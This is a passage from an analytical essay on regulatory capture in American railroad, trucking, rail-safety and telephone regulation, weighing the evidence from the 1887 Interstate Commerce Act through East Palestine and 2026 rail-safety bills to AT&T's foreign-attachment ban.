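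The letter is good evidence of what one well-placed railroad lawyer wanted, but it was a poor forecast of how the commission would behave over the next 25 years.

### Did the railroads want federal regulation?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that they did. Until then, most historians had thought that farmers and other shippers (the customers who send freight) forced regulation on railroads that bitterly resisted it. Harbeson (1967) summarizes Kolko's thesis fairly in a reply that shares its title, *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, with Kolko's book. In Kolko's account, railroads kept starting price wars that they could not stop by private agreement, so they turned to the federal government for stable rates and profits. Kolko called them "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" in the period. He granted that they had not started the movement and could not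 have passed a law without the support of some shippers. But shippers disagreed with each other, and the railroads could always find a group of them to support the bill the railroads preferred. The railroads also thought a federal commission would be safer for them than hostile state legislatures.

Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' biggest pools, is one of the main sources of evidence on this question. In the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard adopts Kolko's account and quotes an 1876 letter in which Fink doubted that voluntary cooperation would work. Fink thought that "governmental supervision and authority may be required to some extent".

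Kolko's use of Fink's later testimony is less reliable. In a 2015 essay for Econlib, Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, two free-market writers, checked it against the record of an 1882 congressional hearing. Kolko quoted Fink as saying that the "first step" should be to legalize pools, but Fink was describing what to do if voluntary efforts failed and the government had to act. Kolko also did not quote the next page, where Fink said it was "much better for government not to interfere at the present stage".

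Bradley and Donway found a similar problem with Kolko's claim that a railroad's attorney wrote the 1876 bill that began the federal campaign. The claim goes back to an anonymous newspaper column, published four years later, which said that the same railroad's representative had spoken in favor of a later bill's principles. The same day, another newspaper reported that he had given that later bill "one of the severest poundings it has yet had". These faults in the book are serious, but they don't make its thesis false, since Fink's 1876 letter still supports a milder version of it.

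In 1885, while running the Union Pacific, Charles Francis Adams Jr. told a Senate committee that he favored a federal commission with no more power than his old one in Massachusetts. When senators made clear that they wanted something stronger, he accepted minor rules and urged them to build slowly. Kolko considered him a cynic who saw how useful a commission could be to the railroads. Bradley and Donway think he was making concessions to head off a harsher law. His words fit both readings, and a company that can't stop a bill will often say the same things as one that wants a bill.

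The strongest objection to Kolko is that the Act banned pools. The railroads' own cartel manager wanted pools to be enforceable, and a lobby that controlled the legislation would hardly have accepted a ban.

The commission's 1902 report is better evidence for Kolko's view. After 1887 the railroads replaced their pools with associations that agreed on rates, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that these violated the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890. The commission wrote in 1902 that the associations were carrying on as before, and that it was hard to see how railroads could operate "without concerted action" of that kind. The law professor Randal Picker quotes the report in another essay from the symposium by Kearney and colleagues. Defending an illegal cartel suggests capture, but an independent regulator could have reached the same view, because railroads have such high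 fixed costs that two lines in a price war can both cut their rates below what it takes to maintain the track. The commission also said that it should supervise the agreements, which was more than the railroads had asked for when they set them up.

Railroads had supported the Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on secret discounts. In his reply, Harbeson accepted that ending the discounts raised the railroads' revenue and made tacit price-fixing easier, but he argued that nobody had shown that published rates rose much or that earnings became unreasonable. The commission gained the power to hold rates down in 1906 and used it after 1910. The same year as Harbeson's reply, the historian Edward Purcell argued that no single group was behind the 1887 Act. Merchants, manufacturers, farmers and some railroads all felt threatened by the new national economy, and each wanted federal protection.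 Albro Martin went furthest, blaming the commission in his 1971 book *Enterprise Denied* for depriving the railroads of capital in the decade before the First World War.

Kolko's critics have the stronger argument about the period after 1906. On the 1887 law, Purcell's answer is the least satisfying but seems closest to the truth, because the law had too many authors to have a single purpose.

### How one rule could help both sides

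The short-haul rule was probably the most important part of the Act. It barred a railroad from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer trip "over the same line, in the same direction" that included the shorter one. The rule applied only when the two trips were made under similar conditions, and lawyers could dispute which conditions were similar. The rule was meant to protect places like Gilman, but it could also raise a railroad's profits.

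Suppose two railroads connect Chicago with New York, and each also passes through a small town that no other line serves. In this example, with invented prices, carrying a ton costs the railroad $8 from either place. Competition has pushed the Chicago price down to $10 a ton, while the towns pay $16. Each railroad carries 300 tons from Chicago and 80 from its town. Before paying for its track, it makes $600 on the Chicago freight and $640 on the town's, or $1,240 in total.

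Now suppose the rule forbids charging the town more than Chicago, and both railroads settle on $13 for everyone. Each town pays $3 less and ships 110 tons, and the profit on that freight falls to $550. Chicago shippers pay $3 more and send only 270 tons by each railroad, but the profit on their freight rises to $1,350. Each railroad now makes $1,900. The towns and the railroads both gain at the expense of the Chicago shippers.

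The $13 price can last because the rule makes a price war more expensive. If one railroad cuts its Chicago price to $12 and takes enough business from the other to carry 350 tons, it makes $50 more on Chicago freight. The cut would be worth making without the rule, but under it the railroad must also charge its town $12, which costs it $70.

Not every railroad would gain. If boats will carry Chicago freight for $10, the railroad can't raise its Chicago price. It has to either give up the Chicago business or cut its town's price to $10 too. Cutting the town's price is the better choice, but it leaves the railroad with only $880.

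Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, model the general case. The short-haul price always falls, and the long-haul price rises unless competition is so strong that no railroad expects to influence it. Whether a railroad's total profit rises depends on which change is larger, which theory alone can't determine. They also think the rule explains how Congress reached agreement. The House mostly listened to small-town shippers and the Senate to railroads, and the two had been deadlocked for a decade, but they agreed on a bill within six weeks of the Wabash ruling.

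### What investors thought

An event study is one way to find out whether the railroads gained. A company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so an unusual movement when news arrives suggests how they think the news will affect those profits. Researchers estimate how the shares would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and compare that with how they actually moved.

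Gilligan and colleagues used monthly stock returns from 1884 to 1888 for 29 railroads in five groups. They added an index of coal companies to represent short-haul shippers, since farmers had no shares to trade. They looked at October and November 1886, when the Supreme Court decided the Wabash case, and April and May 1887, when the commission began work. The table gives the average extra return in each month, in percent, with the standard error in parentheses. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

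| Group | Oct.–Nov. 1886 | Apr.–May 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal companies | 9.1 (4.7) | 6.7 (4.8) |
| Lines between Chicago and the East | 3.3 (3.1) | 7.7 (3.1) |
| Iowa lines | 0.2 (2.6) | 2.1 (2.6) |
| Southern lines | 10.0 (3.1) | 0.1 (3.1) |
| Western lines | 1.2 (2.5) | 3.4 (2.6) |
| Mostly short-haul lines | 1.5 (2.9) | 2.6 (2.9) |

Every estimate is positive, which fits the idea that both sides gained. But only two of the ten railroad figures are clearly different from zero, and both have other possible explanations. Investors in Southern lines may have welcomed the Wabash ruling because it freed railroads from state control of interstate rates. The other figure may reflect the temporary exemptions from the short-haul rule that the commission was granting in the spring of 1887. The commission first interpreted the rule strictly on June 15, after the second period had ended.

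Gilligan and colleagues also found that the lines with the weakest private cartels did not gain more from the Act than other lines, though they should have if it worked by propping up cartels. The larger gains went to lines that earned more revenue per dollar of capital, which the researchers took as a sign of monopoly in small towns. This measure is rough because revenue is not profit, and five groups of railroads are too few to be confident about any pattern.

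The published version, *The economic incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1990), is more cautious. It still finds that railroads and shippers gained as the Act approached, but adds that the commission's early interpretations of the short-haul rule reversed some of the railroads' gains. That reversal should not have happened if the rule was the main source of those gains.

Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, tracked railroad stocks over a longer period. They rose significantly when the Act passed and fell when the courts cut back the commission's powers in the 1890s. Prager took this as support for the view that railroads welcomed regulation because it helped them enforce their cartels.

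The second result seems odd, because the railroads' shares fell when they won cases against the commission. One explanation is that each railroad wanted to escape the rules while its rivals obeyed them. But when one company won the right to cut its long-haul price without cutting its short-haul price, every other company won it too. If that's right, the railroads' lawsuits are not good evidence that regulation hurt the industry.

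After 1910, by contrast, the commission repeatedly refused to let the railroads raise their rates, even as their costs rose. Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, studied the years from 1910 to 1917, when the main cases came in 1911, 1914, 1915 and 1917. The railroads won a partial increase after a rehearing in late 1914, but several of the decisions caused significant and economically meaningful losses for shareholders. When the federal government took over the railroads in December 1917, their shares jumped. Mullin takes the jump as further evidence that the old system had been bad for the railroads, but the government also promised owners an income based on their recent earnings, which investors would have liked in any case.

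These studies can all be right, because the commission had far more power in 1911 than in 1887. At first it could not set rates. It could help stabilize the industry by making prices public, but it had little power to reduce the railroads' profits. Prices in general were also falling until the late 1890s, so a limit on rates would not have cost the railroads much. By 1911 the commission could set maximum rates and suspend increases, and prices were rising, so it could reduce profits just by refusing to let the railroads raise their rates.

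This evidence can prove only so much about capture. Rising share prices show that investors expected the railroads to gain, but not that the railroads arranged it or that the public lost. If the short-haul theory is even partly right, small-town shippers gained too. Falling share prices are more informative, because an industry that controls its regulator should not keep losing money because of the regulator's decisions.

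### A new set of friends

The government gave the railroads back to their owners in 1920, under the new law that promised a fair return. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952; marasmus means wasting away) that the commission began to depend on the railroads in these years. He started from the idea that an agency needs more political supporters than opponents. Until the First World War, the commission's supporters were farmers, shippers and presidents such as Theodore Roosevelt. It then lost their support. Shippers stopped paying attention because the commission had ended the worst abuses, farmers were losing influence as people moved to cities, and Harding and Coolidge had little interest in strict regulation. The railroads had decided to accept the commission, and their support replaced what it had lost.

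Huntington's evidence for this relationship is mostly the railroad industry's praise for the commission. The railroads' trade association called it "eminently qualified" and admired its impartiality, and a railroad lawyer wrote a book to show how well it had done its job. Huntington adds that railroad support helped the commission gain power over other kinds of carrier and resist control by the president. By 1952, trucks and airplanes were taking business from the railroads, and the commission, which relied on the railroads, was declining too. The Supreme Court had upheld the commission in about 93 percent of cases in the late 1930s, but in only 74 percent in the late 1940s.

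This account convincingly explains why an agency might drift toward the industry it regulates, even without bribes or secret letters. It is weaker as proof of capture, because a company might praise a regulator for being fair as easily as for being friendly. Critics at the time mainly attacked Huntington's remedy of moving the commission's regulatory work into the Department of Commerce, under the secretary's general guidance. Huntington replied in *The ICC Re-examined* that one of these critics, Ernest Williams, had not defended the commission's existence.

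The evidence on the cost to customers is better. Federico and Sharp's *The Cost of Railroad Regulation* compares farm prices across states from 1867 to 1967. When transport is cheap, wheat should cost nearly the same everywhere, because traders will move it from cheap places to expensive ones. Wheat prices converged fairly steadily until 1920 and then began to diverge. By the early 1930s they varied as much between states as they had in the late 1860s. Real freight rates followed the railroads' productivity before the war but not after 1920. Federico and Sharp blame the 1920 Act and conclude that it benefited railroad companies in the 1920s and railroad workers in the 1930s.

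Their most dramatic figure is that the cost of sending wheat by rail from Chicago to New York rose from 5 percent of its price in 1917 to 45 percent in 1931. Much of that increase reflects the price of wheat, which was very high during the war and collapsed in the Depression. But freight rates did not fall with it, and the commission had a reason to keep them up because the law aimed at a fair return for the railroads. Congress had set that aim, so if we judge the commission by its statute, as Carpenter suggests, it was doing its job.

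### Trucks, and the end of the commission

The number of registered trucks in the United States passed 1 million in 1920 and 5 million in 1941. A trucking company needs no track of its own and can start with one vehicle, so trucking has never been a natural monopoly. Congress nevertheless put interstate trucks and buses under the commission in 1935, and new trucking companies then needed the commission's permission to enter the business. In the symposium by Kearney and colleagues, law professor Thomas Merrill describes trucking and river barges as naturally competitive industries that the government regulated largely to protect another industry from competition.

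In 1948 the railroads also got an antitrust exemption that they had wanted since the 1890s. A new law exempted their private agreements on rates if the commission approved them.

But this did not save the railroads. The Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 was then the largest in American history. The commission also protected established truckers from new competitors. As Peltzman observed, if the railroads supported trucking regulation to hold back the trucks, the regulation eventually benefited the truckers more.

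Merrill also doubts that the commission controlled as much as it seemed to. Railroads and truckers had to file every price with it, but nearly all the filings piled up unread in offices and warehouses. The system ended the secret discounts that had outraged the public in the 1880s. Otherwise, in his view, it created an "illusion of comprehensive regulation" while companies made most of the important decisions themselves. This is close to what Olney had hoped for. Merrill's account doesn't fit the years from 1910 to 1917, though, when the commission's refusals cost shareholders money.

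Two laws passed in 1980 dismantled most of the system. The Motor Carrier Act opened trucking to new companies, over the opposition of established truckers and their main union, and the Staggers Act let railroads sign private contracts with their customers. Merrill attributes deregulation mainly to the interstate highways, because most shippers no longer feared the railroads once they could use trucks. Simple capture theory does not easily explain these laws, since an industry that controlled its regulator should have been able to keep its protection.

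By then the commission was no longer protecting truckers either. After 1980 many trucking companies failed, and their bankruptcy trustees sued former customers who had openly negotiated discounts and paid less than the officially filed price. The commission tried to stop these suits, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the old law required customers to pay the filed price. Congress had written that requirement to protect small shippers from favoritism.

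Congress abolished the commission at the end of 1995 and gave its few remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. Paul Dempsey, another law professor in the symposium, regrets much of this and points out that the railroads have since merged into four major lines. A coal mine with one railroad and no practical way to use trucks still faces a monopoly.

### A verdict for each period

The evidence does not show that the railroads captured the commission between 1887 and 1906. Investors thought the Act would help the railroads, and they may have been right, but the commission kept trying to use powers that the courts then took away. The railroads weakened the law by suing, which somewhat resembles corrosive capture. But they did so by persuading judges, and the Act was vague enough that the judges may have read it correctly.

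The railroads had not captured the commission between 1906 and 1917. It had real power over rates and used it against them, which lowered their share prices. It may have gone too far, as Albro Martin argued.

Capture becomes plausible after 1920. The commission had lost its old supporters, the railroads now supported it, and customers probably paid more for freight than they needed to. But there is no proof that the commission's decisions resulted from the railroads' influence rather than from the new law's instructions or the Depression.

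The best case for capture is the commission's regulation of trucking between 1935 and 1980. The commission restricted entry even though trucking was not a natural monopoly, and established companies fought to keep the restrictions. The effects were those of entry-barrier capture, and perhaps of strong capture, since the public would probably have been better off with no economic regulation of trucking. The main doubt is whether to blame the commission or Congress, which wrote the restrictions into law and took 45 years to remove them.

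## Who shaped the rules on railroad safety?

The Safety Appliance Act of 1893, the first federal law on railroad safety, gave the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over brakes and couplers 13 years before Congress let it set rates. Railroads generally opposed safety laws as too expensive. They were sometimes right, so their opposition alone is not evidence of capture. A reasonable standard for the public interest is that railroads should promptly adopt any equipment or practice that prevents enough harm to justify its expense.

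### Couplers and brakes

In the 1880s, a worker joined two freight cars by standing between them as they came together, guiding an iron link into a slot and dropping a pin through it. Brakemen slowed the train by climbing along the roofs of the moving cars and turning the hand brakes. In 1893, one in nine trainmen, the workers who did these jobs, was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a government history (McDonald 1993).

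The economic historian Mark Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, credits a small band of regulators, workers and managers with the campaign for automatic couplers and air brakes. An automatic coupler locks when two cars bump together, and a worker can release it without stepping between them. Air brakes let the engineer slow the whole train from the locomotive. Lorenzo Coffin was one of the campaigners. American Heritage's *Lorenzo Coffin* describes him in tears at a test in which a fifty-car train going 40 miles an hour stopped within 500 feet. He then drafted a state law on safety equipment, which the railroads ignored.

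A railroad gained little by buying new couplers on its own, because its cars often traveled in trains with other companies' cars and many designs did not fit together. States were also passing conflicting laws. The railroads' technical body, the Master Car Builders' Association, began to develop common standards. Some railroads joined the states in asking for a federal law, which unions strongly supported. The commission's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, showed how dangerous the work was.

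Congress called the law *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* and gave the companies until January 1, 1898, to install the equipment. Each violation carried a $100 fine. If illegal equipment hurt a worker, the railroad could no longer argue in court that he had accepted the risk by staying in the job. Congress let another industry group, the American Railway Association, propose the standard height for couplers, and the commission adopted its proposal. This industry influence did no obvious harm, since the exact height matters much less than having every railroad use the same one.

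The commission could also extend the deadline. The railroads asked for more time, and the law did not take full effect until August 1900. According to a Federal Railroad Administration timeline, the railroads were struggling financially and could not afford to take unequipped cars out of service.

The table shows deaths and injuries from coupling and uncoupling cars, using McDonald's figures. The last two columns divide those counts by the number of trainmen.

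| Year | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1897 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 1899 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 1901 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1908 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

The law was not the only cause of this. Aldrich points out that railroads began installing the equipment after 1888, before the law required it, partly because it made them more productive. But in his figures the death rate from coupling was about 1.7 per thousand in both 1889 and 1893, so the early voluntary installations had not yet made coupling less deadly. Between 1889 and 1901 the American rate fell by more than half, while the British rate, which the American law did not affect, fell by about a fifth. The injury rate also dropped by 60 percent between 1899 and 1901, as the extended deadline arrived. The law most likely sped up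 a change that had already begun and forced the slower companies to finish installing the equipment.

Trainmen's work became safer, but by less than the coupling figures suggest. In Aldrich's table, the combined death rate from coupling and braking fell by about 2.2 per thousand between 1889 and 1901, but the rate from all causes fell by only 1.2, so the rate from other causes must have risen.

The Act moved policy toward the public interest against the wishes of most railroads, so it was not a product of capture. The extension looks more like corrosive capture, because the railroads asked for it and, judging by the injury figures, many workers probably lost a hand or a finger because of the delay. But Congress had allowed extensions, and the depression of the 1890s had bankrupted many railroads. The commission may simply have judged that it could not enforce the original date.

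Safety rules then became stricter for two decades. In 1903 Congress closed a loophole and required power brakes on half the cars in each train. The commission raised that share to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910. Railroads fought and lost to a 1907 limit on working hours and a 1915 law on locomotive inspection. Aldrich thinks most of the later equipment rules did only modest good, because they dealt with smaller risks. He gives more credit to laws that made accidents expensive. A federal liability law of 1908 raised the cost of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000, which gave railroads a reason to prevent even accidents that no inspector would hear about.

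### Investigating accidents and stopping trains

The Accident Reports Act of 1910 required railroads to report accidents under oath. It also let the commission investigate serious accidents itself, summon witnesses and demand documents. McDonald writes that the railroads disliked having to report but preferred one federal system to a patchwork of state laws and helped work out the terms.

Recorded employee injuries rose from 95,671 in 1910 to 171,417 in 1913, while deaths rose only from 3,382 to 3,715. The work can't have become that much more dangerous in three years, so most of the extra injuries were probably minor ones that railroads had not recorded before. The commission had been regulating with poor information from the industry.

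Collisions were a major cause of death on the railroads, and inventors were selling devices that would stop a train automatically if the engineer missed a signal. In 1906 Congress asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to study these devices. After years of tests and hearings, the commission ordered 49 railroads in June 1922 to install automatic train control on parts of their lines by January 1925, according to Railway Signal Engineer's *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C*. *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* reported that in January 1924 the commission added 45 more railroads and ordered 47 of the first group to equip a second stretch of line.

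Six months later the commission partly retreated. *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924) reports that the commission suspended the order for the 45 new railroads and allowed devices with a manual feature, which let an alert engineer prevent the automatic stop.

In 1922 the railroads testified against the commission's train control order, and the companies that made the equipment testified for it. Both sides had money at stake. In a paper printed by Railway Signaling (1924), railroad signal engineers went through collisions that the commission had cited to justify the order and argued that train control would have prevented far fewer of them than the commission implied. The engineers worked for the railroads, but anyone with the accident reports could check their argument.

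The commission weakened its own order after the industry objected, which is consistent with corrosive capture but doesn't prove it. The original 49 railroads still had to install the equipment, and it was sensible to see how an expensive new device performed before requiring it on smaller lines. To call this capture, we would need evidence that the equipment could have prevented enough collisions on the 45 excused railroads to justify its cost.

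The commission later became stricter. Under a 1937 law, it could require signals and train control on any railroad, and the railroads were to submit their own operating rules for approval. Most did not, and the commission wrote the rules itself. In 1947 it required automatic stops, train control or signals inside the cab wherever trains could travel faster than 79 miles an hour. A railroad could still avoid the expense by running its trains more slowly.

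### The Federal Railroad Administration and Union Pacific

The commission never had general authority over rail safety. If an inspector noticed a danger that no specific law covered, he could tell the railroad but could not make the company fix it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), part of the Department of Transportation, took over this work in 1967. In 1970 a new law, which grew out of talks among railroads, unions, states and the department, let the FRA regulate every area of rail safety. In a history published by the FRA, McDonald praises the agency and its predecessor for cooperating with the railroads instead of confronting them.

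That approach caused a scandal in 2004, when the New York Times reported that Betty Monro, the agency's deputy administrator, had criticized inspectors for being "overly aggressive" toward Union Pacific, the country's largest railroad (reposted by the track workers' union, BMWED, 2004). Monro was an old friend of the railroad's chief Washington lobbyist, and the two had vacationed together.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of allegations that FRA Deputy Administrator attempted to relax safety enforcement* (2004) confirmed that they had taken four trips to Nantucket together while Monro was deputy administrator. Over roughly the same period, the agency proposed about $13 million in fines against Union Pacific. The review called the trips ill-advised because they could look improper, but it found no evidence of favoritism. All eight regional administrators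 denied that Monro had tried to relax enforcement. Union Pacific's final fines had doubled, from about $4.4 million in the three years to 2000 to about $8.9 million in the next three, the largest relative increase among the four major railroads. Bogdanich and Nordberg (2004), in *Head of FRA, facing two inquiries, is quitting*, reported that Monro, by then the agency's acting head, had announced her retirement that month.

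The fines are good evidence against the most serious allegation, but they don't show that enforcement was adequate. Even the higher figure is only about $3 million a year, a small sum for a company of that size. In *Safety-Related Findings and Recommendations*, Inspector General Kenneth Mead (2005) noted that Union Pacific had the worst accident rate of the four major railroads but ranked third in inspections per mile its trains traveled. Its accident rate had risen by 7 percent, compared with 1 percent for the industry. Mead found this hard to understand. The agency had fewer than 450 inspectors for 230,000 miles of rail, and he asked it to use accident data to decide where to send them.

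Union Pacific had also ranked third from 1998 to 2000, so the low inspection rate probably did not begin with Monro. A shortage of inspectors and poor use of data could explain it without any favoritism toward the railroad. Cultural capture is also possible, since the agency's leaders believed in what they called partnership, which meant discussing problems with railroad executives and relying less on fines. But partnership can also be a sensible way to use a small staff. Mead wanted the agency to recognize when partnership had stopped working, not to abolish it. The case for capture fails mainly on the third condition, because nobody showed that the friendship or the company's complaints changed a decision.

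### Two expensive technologies

Mead also found that by mid-2004 the agency had left five safety rules unfinished for more than five years. One was meant to help railroads introduce positive train control, a modern version of what the commission had ordered in 1922. The system tracks a train's position and speed, and brakes it automatically if the engineer is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast.

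In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. The railroads were not ready in time. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and those chemicals rather than break the law, and Congress moved the deadline to 2018, with extensions possible to 2020. *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control* gives an interim count of 45,933 miles equipped out of about 57,848 required. The railroads finished in December 2020, 114 years after Congress first asked for a study of automatic control.

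The threat to stop service was effective lobbying and plausibly caused the first extension. But the railroads also faced real difficulties. Every railroad's locomotives had to work with the equipment on other railroads' tracks, and the companies had to obtain radio frequencies and put up thousands of antennas. The FRA itself had estimated that the system would cost about twenty times the value of its safety benefits.

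Whether the delay counts as capture therefore depends on the model of the public interest. If the public interest is whatever Congress required in 2008, the delay clearly shifted policy away from it, although Congress approved the later dates. If it means spending money where it prevents the most harm, the original deadline may have been the mistake. A cost estimate of this kind omits some things people care about, such as the fear that a single preventable disaster can cause, but it makes a finding of capture hard to defend.

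The dispute over electronic brakes was similar. With ordinary air brakes, a change in air pressure travels down the train, so the rear cars start to brake later than the front ones. An electronic signal reaches every car almost at once. In 2015 the Department of Transportation required electronic brakes on certain long trains carrying crude oil and other flammable liquids. The railroads objected that the brakes were costly and added little safety. Later that year Congress ordered new tests and a new cost-benefit study, and in 2018 the department repealed the rule after concluding that its costs would exceed its benefits.

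The railroads worked for the repeal. But they were carrying much less crude oil than the department had expected when it wrote the rule, so the brakes could prevent fewer accidents. A new administration had taken office between the two estimates, which is a good reason to check the second one carefully. The repeal was a case of capture only if the second estimate was badly wrong and the industry helped make it wrong.

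### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Eleven of the derailed cars carried hazardous materials. Three days later, officials released and burned vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical, from five tank cars because they feared an explosion. The electronic brake rule, whose repeal many people blamed, would not have covered this train because it carried too few cars of flammable liquid.

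The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue binding rules, found that an overheated wheel bearing caused the derailment. Video showed the bearing on fire more than 20 miles before the derailment, according to ABC News' *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern interfered with derailment probe*, but trackside detectors failed to measure its temperature accurately. No federal standards covered how a railroad should respond to a bearing alarm. PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks* reports that one person in Atlanta was monitoring alerts from every detector on Norfolk Southern's network.

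The investigators also found that the burn was unnecessary. The tank cars were cooling, and experts at the company that made the chemical did not expect them to explode. Norfolk Southern and its contractors did not pass this on to the officials who made the decision. The railroad replied that it had other reasons for concern, including faulty pressure valves, and that nothing had prevented the chemical company from speaking up.

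Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, accused Norfolk Southern of abusing its role in the investigation. The board lets companies take part to supply facts, but Homendy said the railroad repeatedly delayed or withheld information and twice provided it only after she threatened a subpoena. A contractor told investigators it had kept no record of the tank cars' temperatures, but they later found text messages showing it had. Norfolk Southern said it had cooperated fully. If Homendy was right, the company tried to influence the investigation and failed, since the board's findings went against it. The board could compel evidence and had its own experts.

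No rules covered detectors, so each railroad decided how hot a bearing could get before a train had to stop. This gap suited the industry, but that does not prove the industry created it. To show corrosive capture, we would need a record of the FRA considering such a rule and dropping it under pressure from the railroads.

### Congress after the derailment

In 2023 Ohio's two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, sponsored a bill that would have set standards for detectors and inspections and required at least two crew members on each train. ABC News reports that it stalled in the Senate because Republicans and the railroads resisted it.

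In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 54 to 11 to add a new version of the Railway Safety Act to a large transportation bill, despite opposition from the rail industry. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that President Trump endorsed the measure while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. The committee then approved the whole bill 62 to 2 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026).

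The Association of American Railroads (2026) complained that the bill contained "extraneous mandates under the veil of safety" that had little to do with the causes of accidents like East Palestine. That is a fair objection to the crew requirement, because the East Palestine train already had three people in its cab. Unions also have an interest in a rule that protects their members' jobs. But the objection is weak against the detector standards, which deal directly with what went wrong.

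The bill faced more trouble in the Senate. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) reported in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that in July Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs one of the committees responsible, was leaning against attaching the rail measure to a temporary extension of existing transportation programs. The administration had asked for the measure to be attached a day earlier. On October 2 the News and Sentinel, a West Virginia newspaper, complained in *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026) that politicians had "sat on their hands" since the derailment. It was supporting a smaller bill to raise the pay of federal rail inspectors, who earn one pay level less than comparable accident investigators. Better pay might help the agency keep its own experts and depend less on the railroads for advice.

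The railroads' opposition helps explain why reform stalled, but the three-part test does not fit a stalled bill very well, because Congress left policy where it was instead of moving it toward the industry. Some members may also have opposed the bill because they thought it too expensive. The House committee's vote shows that the railroads can lose when the unions and the president oppose them.

Existing rules are in dispute too. The 1970 law lets the Secretary of Transportation waive a safety rule, after a hearing, if the waiver is in the public interest and consistent with safety. A waiver can let a railroad try a better method that the rule's writers did not foresee, or it can gradually weaken the rule. Both are possible in track inspection, now that machines can measure the position of the rails. According to BMWED (2026), the House committee voted 35 to 31 in May 2026 to write into law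 the requirement for visual inspections twice a week, with machines as a supplement. That would make it harder for the agency to relax the requirement, but also to update it if machines prove better at finding defects. Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements* reports a similar dispute over the rules for certifying dispatchers and signal workers. In both cases, the most useful evidence would be accident and defect rates on lines that have tried the looser rule, collected by someone other than the railroads.

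## Did AT&T use safety arguments to keep rivals out?

For most of the twentieth century, Americans rented their telephones from the local telephone company, which forbade them to connect anything else to the line. AT&T, which owned most of the network, argued that other firms' equipment could injure repair workers or spoil other people's calls. Some of those dangers were real. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the state commissions were economic regulators, supervising a monopoly's prices and terms, but for decades an argument about safety helped decide who could sell a telephone.

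### Theodore Vail's bargain

AT&T's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies began to offer telephone service. By 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. Many towns had two systems that did not connect, so a shop that wanted calls from everyone had to pay for two telephones. Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted one system for the whole country. He accepted that a company without competitors should answer to public regulators, as long as they let it earn a fair return. Samuel Insull had proposed the same arrangement for electricity in 1898.

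Vail had a good argument, since a telephone is more useful when it can reach more people. But AT&T was buying rivals and refusing to connect many others to its long-distance lines, and in 1913 the Justice Department sued. That December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, sent the attorney general a letter now called the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies, and to let independent companies use its long-distance lines.

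The letter did not require two systems in the same city to connect, and AT&T could still buy companies that did not compete with it. In 1921 Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law, and the commission approved almost all of AT&T's proposed purchases. State commissions often refused to license a second telephone company where one already operated. These decisions are weak evidence of capture, because a regulator who believed that telephone service was a natural monopoly would have made them without pressure from AT&T.

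### The ban on foreign attachments

It is much harder to argue that telephones themselves were a natural monopoly. AT&T controlled them through the tariff it filed with the FCC, which replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission as the federal telephone regulator in 1934. The tariff banned "foreign attachments", meaning any device the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric made nearly all the equipment customers used, so the ban also protected its sales. State regulators accepted this arrangement. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) recalled that the telephone company there had a monopoly on supplying equipment, at rates the state commission set.

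The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear the speaker. Its maker complained to the FCC about AT&T's ban on the device in 1948. The FCC dismissed the complaint seven years later, mainly on the ground that the cup made the speaker's voice less clear to the listener. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 1956. Judge David Bazelon pointed out that a customer could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The court said customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

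The FCC then ordered AT&T to stop banning harmless devices. AT&T filed a new tariff in 1957 that still banned all devices that linked the telephone network to another communications system, even harmless ones. The FCC let the tariff take effect, and when people asked about such devices, it cited the ban without questioning it.

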